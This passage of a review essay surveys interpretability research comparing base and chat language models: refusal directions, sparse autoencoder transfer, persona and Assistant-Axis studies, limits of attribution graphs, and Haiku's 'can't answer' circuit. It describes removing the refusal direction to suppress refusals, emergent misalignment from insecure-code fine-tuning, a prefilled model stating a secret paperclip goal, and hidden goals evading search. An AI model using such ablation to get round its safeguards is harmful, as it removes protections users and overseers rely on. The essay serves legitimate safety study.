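Refusal should be a hard case for this view, because developers deliberately train for it. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models and the chat model made from each. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is called Vicuna. Each model responded to 100 harmful instructions from the public test set JailbreakBench, always taking its most probable next token. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot"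 or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

The base models needed dialogue labels. Qwen's base model worked with the template of its chat version. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers altered the template slightly. For LLaMA, they used plain user and assistant labels and removed Vicuna's usual opening, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, so that the model could not get the behaviour from the description. With these prompts, the comparison comes close to isolating the difference between checkpoints.

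Kissane and colleagues then asked whether base and chat models refuse by the same means. They used a method from Arditi and colleagues, who had found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. The direction is the difference between the average activation on harmful instructions and the average on harmless ones, here with 32 pairs:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32}\mathbf{x}_j^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32}\mathbf{x}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

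Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{r}$ to the residual stream should make the model refuse more. Removing it, by subtracting from every activation the part that points along $\mathbf{r}$, should make it refuse less:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r}/\|\mathbf{r}\|$$

Adding a direction computed from the chat model made the base models refuse more than 88 percent of the harmful requests, and could make them refuse harmless ones too. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the refusal rates alone, because two models could give the same refusal through different mechanisms. In these two families, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already used.

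The LLaMA 1 base model behaved differently. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to do it. Removing this direction did not stop either the base model or Vicuna from refusing, although Vicuna did stop when the direction removed came from its own activations.

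LLaMA 1 is also the oldest of the three, and its web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, when the internet already held many ChatGPT transcripts, including refusals. A newer base model may have learned to refuse by predicting what ChatGPT wrote. If so, a study of the base model can find the mechanism, but the model learned it from the output of a chatbot that another developer had post-trained. Finding it there is therefore weak evidence that models learn the parts of the mechanism from ordinary human writing.

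Commenters on the post pointed out other problems with the pretraining data besides transcripts. Qwen2's included instruction data and synthetic text from Qwen 1.5 models, and the same may hold for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's to remove unsafe utterances. Kissane and colleagues added this to their limitations and accept that it could blur the line between base and chat models. Another test in the comments used Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on the Pile, a dataset that predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13 percent of the harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt opened with Vicuna's description of a helpful assistant, though a number of these refusals were incompetent. Older text therefore seems to be enough to produce some sort of refusal, but it is less clear whether it is enough to produce the kind that assistants give. LLaMA 1's odd results might also come from its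 being a weaker model.

### Dictionaries that carry over

If post-training mostly reuses what is already in the base model, a dictionary of features learned from that model should also describe the chat model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), an earlier report by the same four researchers, tests this. They trained one SAE on the middle layer of each model in three base and chat pairs, using the Pile. Then they spliced each SAE into the other model of its pair, replacing the activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction loses information the model needs, the model gets worse at predicting text. The table gives the chat models' prediction loss (lower is better).

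| Chat model | No SAE | Its own SAE | The base model's SAE | Activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 10.37 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 12.99 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 12.45 |

For Mistral, the base model's SAE does almost as well as the chat model's own but needs more active features per token (126 against 101). For Qwen, it does slightly better. For Gemma, it fails almost completely. The researchers attribute this failure to post-training, which changed the weights of Gemma v1 2B far more than it usually changes a model's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a separate study of fine-tuned models, also found poor overall performance on Gemma-2b and concluded that transfer depends on the model and on how it was fine-tuned.

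Even in the successful pairs, transfer fails for some activations. Every figure in the table excludes activations with unusually large norms, which make up less than 1 percent of the total and mostly belong to line breaks and the token that marks the start of a text. An SAE from the other model reconstructs these so badly that the errors spread to later tokens. Fixing this takes little further training. After training on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, Mistral's base SAE matched one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

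Galichin and colleagues extended the test to six pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Moving a base model's SAE from web text to chat data raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Moving it from the base model's activations to the chat model's added only another 2 or 3, so the change of text increased the error more than the change of weights did. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no increase, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. This is another case in which a "base" model is already partly a model of chat.

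Kissane and colleagues had explained transfer by the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues find this incomplete. On 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat models' activations diverged substantially (a cosine similarity below 0.9), yet the base SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations there. It did so with different features. They measured the overlap as

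$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

where $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of features active on the same token in the two models. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. They call this feature drift, and it is probably the most exact statement of the view: the dictionary stays largely the same, while post-training changes which entries are active and when.

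Averages over thousands of tokens can still hide the loss of one important direction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) re-examined the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. An SAE trained on the chat model's activations over the Pile largely missed it. It took more than 32 of its features to approximate the direction better than a single feature from an SAE trained on real conversations. The frequency rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet study predicts this, since harmful instructions are rare in web text. Surprisingly, an SAE trained on the base model's activations over conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations over the Pile. For this direction, the text used to train the SAE mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model.

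Researchers might therefore have found refusal features in a base model if they had run it on enough dialogue. Anthropic's dictionaries, which were trained on pretraining text, mostly lacked these features. Features from a base model's SAE can also steer whether a chat model admits ignorance.

### The assistant as a character from the training text

Marks and colleagues propose a reason why so much should carry over from base models to chat models. They argue that to predict a novel or a forum thread, a model has to work out what each speaker wants and how that person would go on, so during pretraining it learns to simulate many characters, which they call personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and a user of a chat model is mainly talking to that character. They do not claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how complete it is. Anthropic writes in *persona selection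 model*, its short announcement of the post, that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as an update on evidence about who is speaking. If $c$ is a possible character and the training example is a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x)$$

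Suppose a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one to insert a security hole into some code. A single example of such code then multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by ten. The number is invented, but the pattern fits a well-known result. Models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also express a wish to harm people. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which makes sense if the code is then no longer evidence about the writer's character. Marks and colleagues think the strict form of this view is too strong for the evidence as a whole.

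Proponents of this view also cite evidence from inside the model. In GPT-4o, researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls this spread of bad behaviour and also activates on quotations from disreputable characters in pretraining documents. In another case, experimenters started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. No part of its post-training plausibly rewarded that answer, but paperclips are the standard example in writing about AI takeover.

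Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character directly, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each chat model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, by combining five instructions per role with 240 questions. That gives 1,200 replies per role, and the average activation over the replies that sufficiently expressed a role represents it as a vector. The main axis along which these vectors differ had professional, assistant-like roles at one end and fantastical ones at the other. The default assistant sat almost at the edge, 0.03 from the end on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers then defined an Assistant Axis as

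$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\bar{\mathbf{x}}_r$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_r$ the average when it fully plays role $r$. Pushing the chat models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on other identities. Qwen, told that it was a debugger and asked its name, normally gave its real one. Under steering it became "Alex Carter", a developer with over a decade of experience.

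Two of the paper's tests used base checkpoints. In one, the researchers gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B replies written by the chat version and repeated the analysis. The main axes were nearly identical. I would expect some similarity from any capable model, though, because the base model only had to read the replies, and a bard's verse differs from an analyst's report in vocabulary and style.

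The other test is stronger evidence because it changed what base models write. The researchers used the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base versions. A base model has no assistant to ask about, so they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end made the speakers more likely to describe supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, and to call themselves friendly or helpful. Mentions of a spiritual or religious purpose fell significantly in both models. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training later added other associations, such as being an AI.

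This fits what Claude 3 Sonnet said when its assistant feature was suppressed, that it was a person who was there to help. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and different directions. The axis also came from chat models, so the steering test shows that the direction already had a related meaning in the base model, but not that someone with only the base model would have singled it out.

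### Planning a rhyme without an assistant

Several of the best-known results about Claude 3.5 Haiku have nothing to do with any character. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it, and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The attribution graph showed that Haiku planned the rhyme before writing the second line, rather than looking for one only at the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, activated by features for the sound that the rhyme required. The planned word then influenced the words leading up to it, including "like".

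The researchers tested this by intervening at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" instead, the line ended in "green", and Haiku wrote the rest of it to fit. Changing the last word in advance therefore changed the words leading up to it, which is good evidence of planning.

The finding doesn't depend on Haiku being an assistant, because the couplet was plain text to continue, like the sentence about Dallas and the prompts in the paper's studies of addition and of opposites in several languages. Pretraining also encourages such planning, since a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict the second line of a couplet better.

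The weights, however, were those of the chat model. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, chat models that receive text outside a dialogue continue it much as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a data file and continued the file. It therefore seems likely that Haiku's base model plans its rhymes too, although running the couplet on that checkpoint would test this directly.

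### Having the parts without knowing the connections

Even if a base model contains every part of the refusal mechanism, researchers may not be able to tell from it which parts the assistant uses. An experiment by Galichin and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B illustrates this. They used an SAE trained on the base model to pick out the features that respond more to harmful instructions than to harmless ones. They did this once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, then used each set of features to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

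| 64 features chosen from | Similarity to the refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| the base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Every feature in both rows came from the base model's dictionary, so in that sense the base model already had all the parts. But only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both sets. A researcher who studied only the base model would have chosen mostly the wrong features and had little control over the assistant's refusals.

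The contrast may be exaggerated because the experiment changed the format along with the weights. The chat model received its full template, while the base model received only the instruction and a line break. Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent in base models, but Kissane and colleagues found it when they supplied dialogue labels. With labels, the base model might have activated more of the right features.

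Even where the mechanism is the same, its strength matters. The same direction could produce a refusal rate of 48 percent in one model and 90 percent in another from the same family, but no developer would treat the two as equally safe. The studies that found the most reuse also relied on the chat model to know what to look for. Kissane and colleagues, for example, judged their base-model SAEs against the chat model's refusal direction. Researchers who want to see what is new in the chat model can instead use crosscoders, which learn one dictionary shared by both models (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

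Some effects of post-training do seem to be missing from the base model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user promises one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a simple probability problem, which Claude likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the message at the moment the coin lands, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The bias appeared across many variants of the prompt but not in the base model, so studying the base model alone would not have revealed it. The Assistant's preferences had affected the model's prediction of an event in the user's turn, even though the model was not writing as the Assistant.

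Researchers don't yet know how much post-training can add. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. They expect much more post-training to make chat models less like their base models. They also warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers have found so much reuse partly because their tools detect reused features more easily.

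## The view that the traces are too incomplete to decide

A sceptic can deny that attribution graphs settle which parts of the assistant post-training built, while accepting that the assistant deserves study in its own right and that base models hold many of its parts. The graphs describe a substitute model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, on prompts that researchers picked because the method worked on them. Saying that post-training built a mechanism implies that the base model lacked it. To show that a mechanism is absent, researchers need a method that rarely misses mechanisms that are present, and attribution graphs leave out much of the model's computation.

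Lindsey and colleagues concede most of these premises. The dispute is over how much their findings can establish in spite of them.

### Chosen prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, but they say the rate is difficult to quantify. Their published case studies all come from that successful quarter. They call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools" and add that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

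This bias matters because nobody knows whether the method can trace the kinds of change that post-training makes. If half of those changes affected what the model attends to and half affected the links between features, the published cases would mostly show changes to the links, because those are what the graphs record.

The rhyming couplets show how hard it is to interpret a failure to find features. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not plan every rhyme, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may lack features for some of the planned words. If someone ran the same poems through the base model with its own CLT and found planning in a third of them, the difference could mean that post-training had improved Haiku's planning, or only that the two CLTs had learned features for different words.

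Lindsey and colleagues tried to settle on the case studies before running their validation experiments. They therefore chose cases whose graphs looked interesting, which is less worrying than choosing cases that had already passed a test.

### What the substitute leaves out

The often-quoted figure that the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original half of the time comes from the 18-layer research model. Ameisen and colleagues measured it on text like that used in pretraining, keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The 18-layer model had no post-training, so we can't use the figure to judge how well a CLT captures an assistant. The figure also describes the replacement model running on its own, where errors build up from layer to layer, whereas the graphs use a local version.

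For Haiku, the largest CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model. The graphs represent the part that the CLT fails to reconstruct as error nodes, which can't be traced further back. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, about 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the rest came from error nodes.

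Error nodes sometimes hide what a safety researcher would want to know. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for password-stealing malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Features related to refusal were active at the "Assistant" label, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. Post-training may have taught the model to recognise disguised requests, or pretraining may have taught it to read bad spelling, and the graph is consistent with either explanation.

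The labels on the features that do appear can also be wrong. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For example, they had mislabelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. A refusal feature can't be checked this way because no complete list of harmful requests exists, and the researchers expect labels for such features to be less reliable.

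### Attention, inactive features and split concepts

The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they leave out the entire induction mechanism in the passage about Aunt Sally. Ameisen and colleagues met the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified option B as correct.

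Post-training might work largely by changing attention, for example by making the model attend to the dangerous part of a request before it replies. The graph would then show information arriving from that part of the request, but not that post-training had caused the model to attend to it. Part of the jailbreak trace in the Haiku study has this gap.

Graphs also include only active features, although a model's behaviour can depend on a feature that another one has switched off. To explain why an assistant invents an answer, a researcher may need to know why the features for declining to answer stayed inactive. With tens of millions of inactive features, it is not obvious which ones to examine. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a famous name and one with an unknown name, and focused on features that were active in at least one of the two. This works when the researcher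 can guess a suitable pair. The omission of inactive features is a serious limit for studies of post-training, much of which consists of teaching a model not to write things it otherwise would.

A third difficulty is that one concept may correspond to many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. Larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also had more specialised features than smaller ones. If a feature for apologising appears in the chat model's dictionary but not in the base model's, the chat model may have a new mechanism, or its dictionary may have split a mechanism that both models share into different features. Grouping features into supernodes helps with a single graph, but researchers must still use their own judgement to compare models.

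Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features. The result may not apply to Haiku, because synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations and Haiku's graphs use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of an SAE. But no one can run the same check on Haiku without a list of its true features, which no one has.

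### The right output by the wrong route

Even a graph without error nodes could be wrong. A CLT learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs, but it could do so through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the CLT's steps match the model's.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so that they knew the true circuit. The network takes four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes

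$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. It does this in two steps. The first layer tests each pair for a difference:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The values $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

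$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This gives 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true. These features wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer, which is possible because CLT features can write to later layers. Four more features handled the cases in which a pair was equal. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, kept the two steps separate.

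A simplified version of the CLT's solution fits in one line:

$$i = \sum_{s=\pm 1}\;\sum_{t=\pm 1} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

If $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, the term with $s=t=1$ is $2+2-3=1$ and the other three are zero. If either pair is equal, no term can exceed $2-3$, so the total is zero. The formula agrees with the network on all 16 inputs, but it goes from input to answer in a single step and never uses $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. Working out a few cases by hand shows where the two part ways:

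| Case | Original network | One-step version |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1, b=-1, c=1, d=-1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a=1, b=-1, c=1, d=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| First case again, with $e$ set to 0 between the layers | 0 | 1 |
| $a=2, b=-1, c=1, d=1$ (outside the training data) | 1 | 0 |

The training loss favours the shortcut because the sparsity penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, while two separate features, one per layer, have lengths that add up to 2. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the amount added for writing to extra layers. An early feature that writes to many layers can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a chain of features that follows the model's actual steps.

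The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while comparably trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In the CLT's graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers accounted for nearly all of the contribution to the output.

The researchers also compared graphs for a passage in the MIT software licence, where Gemma continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The CLT's graph looked like plain memorisation, with a few early features for the exact words leading straight to the output. The graph from per-layer transcoders also had a group of late features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these were active on unrelated text too. When the researchers steered those features negatively, Gemma wrote "selling". Steering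 had a similar effect on a made-up licence, so the CLT seems to have missed a general mechanism.

This doesn't prove that the CLT's account of the licence is wrong, since no one knows Gemma's true circuit. The two transcoders also came from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed. Haiku's CLT keeps at least some intermediate steps, such as Texas in its graph for Dallas, but a short path in a Haiku graph may still stand for a longer one in the model. If a graph connects the Assistant label directly to features for declining, post-training might have created that link, or it might have changed one step in a chain that the CLT compressed.

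### What interventions can confirm

Defenders of the method can reply that its main tests act on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". An artefact of the CLT would be unlikely to do that. Ameisen and colleagues also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts. The effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted.

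However, some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. The researchers use constrained patching. Suppose feature A in layer 1 activates feature B in layer 3, which activates feature C in layer 7. The researchers alter A, calculate once how this changes each MLP output up to layer 3, and hold the outputs at those values. After layer 3, the original model runs freely. If they instead added A's vectors at every layer while the model ran, they could count the same effect twice, since the change in layer 2 may cause part of the change in layer 3.

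Holding the MLP outputs fixed also prevents the MLPs from responding to the intervention, and the attention patterns are usually frozen as well. Everything between A and B is then linear, and the edge from A to B is defined as that linear effect. If the virtual weight is 0.4 and the researcher lowers A by 5, the input to B falls by 2, even if A and B are unrelated in the model's normal operation. The change in C is informative because the original MLPs between layers 3 and 7 help produce it, so it could differ from what the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's output, which is easy to interpret and free of these artefacts.

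In the 18-layer model, the local replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The tests in the case studies are also coarse. The researchers usually alter a whole supernode, try several intervention layers and use the one with the largest effect. To change the output, they often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation, and the unknown-name case also needed large strengths. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that each intervention captures only part of the real mechanism and so has to be stronger to compensate.

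The Boolean network shows that a successful test on the output can fail to establish how that output was computed. In the first case in the table, one CLT feature writes $e$, $g$ and $i$. Removing its contribution to the first layer sets $e$ and $g$ to zero, and the original second layer then computes $i = 0$. The CLT's graph predicts the same drop, although it shows the feature setting $i$ directly. A researcher would have to change $e$ alone to expose the mistake, but the CLT has no feature that does this. Interventions on features can confirm a step that the dictionary contains, as with Texas, but they are a poor way to find one it lacks.

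Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies only as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. Incomplete graphs can support that claim. If suppressing some features reliably changes what Haiku does, those features matter to its behaviour, however much else the graph omits. The sceptic's objection is much stronger against the claim that post-training created the mechanism, because tracing a chat model can't establish that by itself.

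### How much a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule shows why Lindsey and colleagues expect a search that finds nothing to add so little to a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous before the search, and $q$ the probability that the search would find the danger if it were there. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

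$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 10 percent and $q$ at 25 percent, the result is about 7.7 percent, so the search has lowered the probability only slightly. With $q$ at 95 percent, it would be about 0.6 percent. These numbers are invented, and the one-in-four success rate on prompts is not an estimate of $q$. A hidden goal might be easier to find than an average mechanism if it affects every conversation, but much harder if it becomes active only in rare circumstances, since researchers would first need a prompt that triggers it.

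The same arithmetic applies to searches of the base model. Suppose researchers trace a refusal circuit in Haiku, then search its base model for the same circuit and find nothing. If they had only a one-in-four chance of finding the circuit there even if it existed, the result would barely favour the conclusion that post-training built it. Behavioural tests may answer this question better than graphs. In such tests, base models from other developers refused many harmful requests once researchers supplied dialogue labels.

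### Repairs and doubts since the Haiku study

Anthropic addressed the attention problem four months after the original papers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from how an attention head decides where to look. It multiplies the activation at the current position, $\mathbf{x}_q$, by the activation at an earlier position, $\mathbf{x}_k$, by way of a learned matrix $W_{QK}$. If an SAE writes each activation as a sum of features with strengths $f$ and directions $\mathbf{d}$, the attention score splits into pairs of features:

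$$\mathbf{x}_q^{T} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\, f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\; \mathbf{d}_i^{T} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{d}_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

The largest terms show which features drew the head's attention. At the second "Aunt", the important heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers prevented those heads from matching the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads matched features that mark a correct answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed Haiku's choice.

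To separate the contributions of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues' new method replaces the CLT with SAEs at every layer. As a result, links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand. An attention head also divides its attention among all positions, and the method doesn't automatically show why the head passed over other positions. In the multiple-choice case, error nodes hid how information from the question had helped to mark "1945" as correct. The published examples cover repetition, antonyms, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions, but not refusals. Outside researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* described another way to split attention scores into readable parts that year, and noted that the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular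 token.

Other researchers came to doubt the dictionaries themselves. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in kinds of user prompts that had not appeared in training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. Because of this and similar results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) likewise found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve performance, although it leaves open whether they are useful for other tasks.

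These results weaken the case for using SAEs as detectors more than the case for tracing circuits. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. They did not write down their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison, so for now the evidence for this advantage is their own impression.

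## Why the assistant says it does not know, and why it sometimes invents an answer

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues plain text about Michael Batkin, a made-up athlete, it says he plays pickleball. But it apologises if a user asks about him in the dialogue format, even when the user wants a one-word answer. Lindsey and colleagues think finetuning taught the Assistant not to guess. If so, finetuning should have left behind a circuit that stops the guess.

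The contrast can't show that it did, because both formats were run on the same weights. The unfinished sentence also breaks off where only the name of a sport fits, whereas a question can be answered with an apology. The contrast is useful mainly because it gave the researchers a place to look.

### What makes Haiku decline

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced "I", the first token of the apology. Active features related to sports made the model more likely to name a sport, but a parallel path outweighed them. A group of features labelled "can't answer" is at the centre of that path. In other dialogues, these features are active where the Assistant challenges the premise of a user's question or says it has too little information to answer.

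The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active on Human/Assistant prompts in general, so Haiku seems to start any dialogue with some tendency to decline. Features for unfamiliar names add to that tendency. They get input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a generic feature for first names, so they too may be active whenever a name appears, unless something turns them off.

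Lindsey and colleagues labeled these features "unfamiliar name" because of what they connect to in the circuit. The text examples alone show only that the features respond to last names. The label is therefore not separate evidence that the circuit works as described.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features are either inactive or weaker than they were for Batkin. In the graph, features specific to Jordan inhibit the "can't answer" features. They also activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features too. This group is active when a user asks about people or things that the model probably has information about.

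Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls it counter-intuitive that Claude by default declines to speculate and answers only when something inhibits this reluctance. Outside the dialogue format, Haiku named a sport for Batkin straight away, so the default belongs to the assistant and not to everything the weights can do. Lindsey and colleagues inferred this default from the connections in a few graphs about named people and did not check it over a broad sample of questions. A request for a recipe or a sum might involve other features.

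### The balance of inputs

Whether a "can't answer" feature becomes active depends on the sum of its inputs, as for any feature in an attribution graph. The numbers below, including the threshold of 2.0, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue features | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Unfamiliar-name features | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Known-answer and known-entity features | −0.5 | −4.0 |
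| Features for the particular person | 0 | −1.0 |
| Sum | +4.5 | −1.8 |

For Batkin, the sum exceeds the threshold and Haiku declines. For Jordan, the sum is far below the threshold, so nothing competes with "Basketball". Without the dialogue features, Batkin's sum would be 1.5, too low to activate the feature, and the sports features would determine the answer. This would explain why Haiku completes the plain sentence with pickleball, although that sentence differs from the question in other ways too.

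The known-answer features have a small negative input even for Batkin, because Lindsey and colleagues found them active on his prompt at 28 percent of their level for Jordan. Haiku still assigned a probability of 99.7 percent to "I", the first word of its apology. Partial activation of these features, whether or not it reflects real recognition, is evidently not enough to make the model answer.

### Pushing the circuit in both directions

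Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku invent a sport, as expected if those features suppress the apology. The opposite change on the Jordan prompt made Haiku express doubt about a fact it otherwise gets right. The table shows how the most likely first words of the reply changed. The strengths of the changes are multiples of each feature group's highest activation on the two unaltered prompts.

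| Prompt | Change | First words of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | start of an apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "known answer" at +5 | chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | "can't answer" at −10 | chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Jordan | none | basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "can't answer" at +20 | start of an apology 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | "known answer" at −20 | sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |

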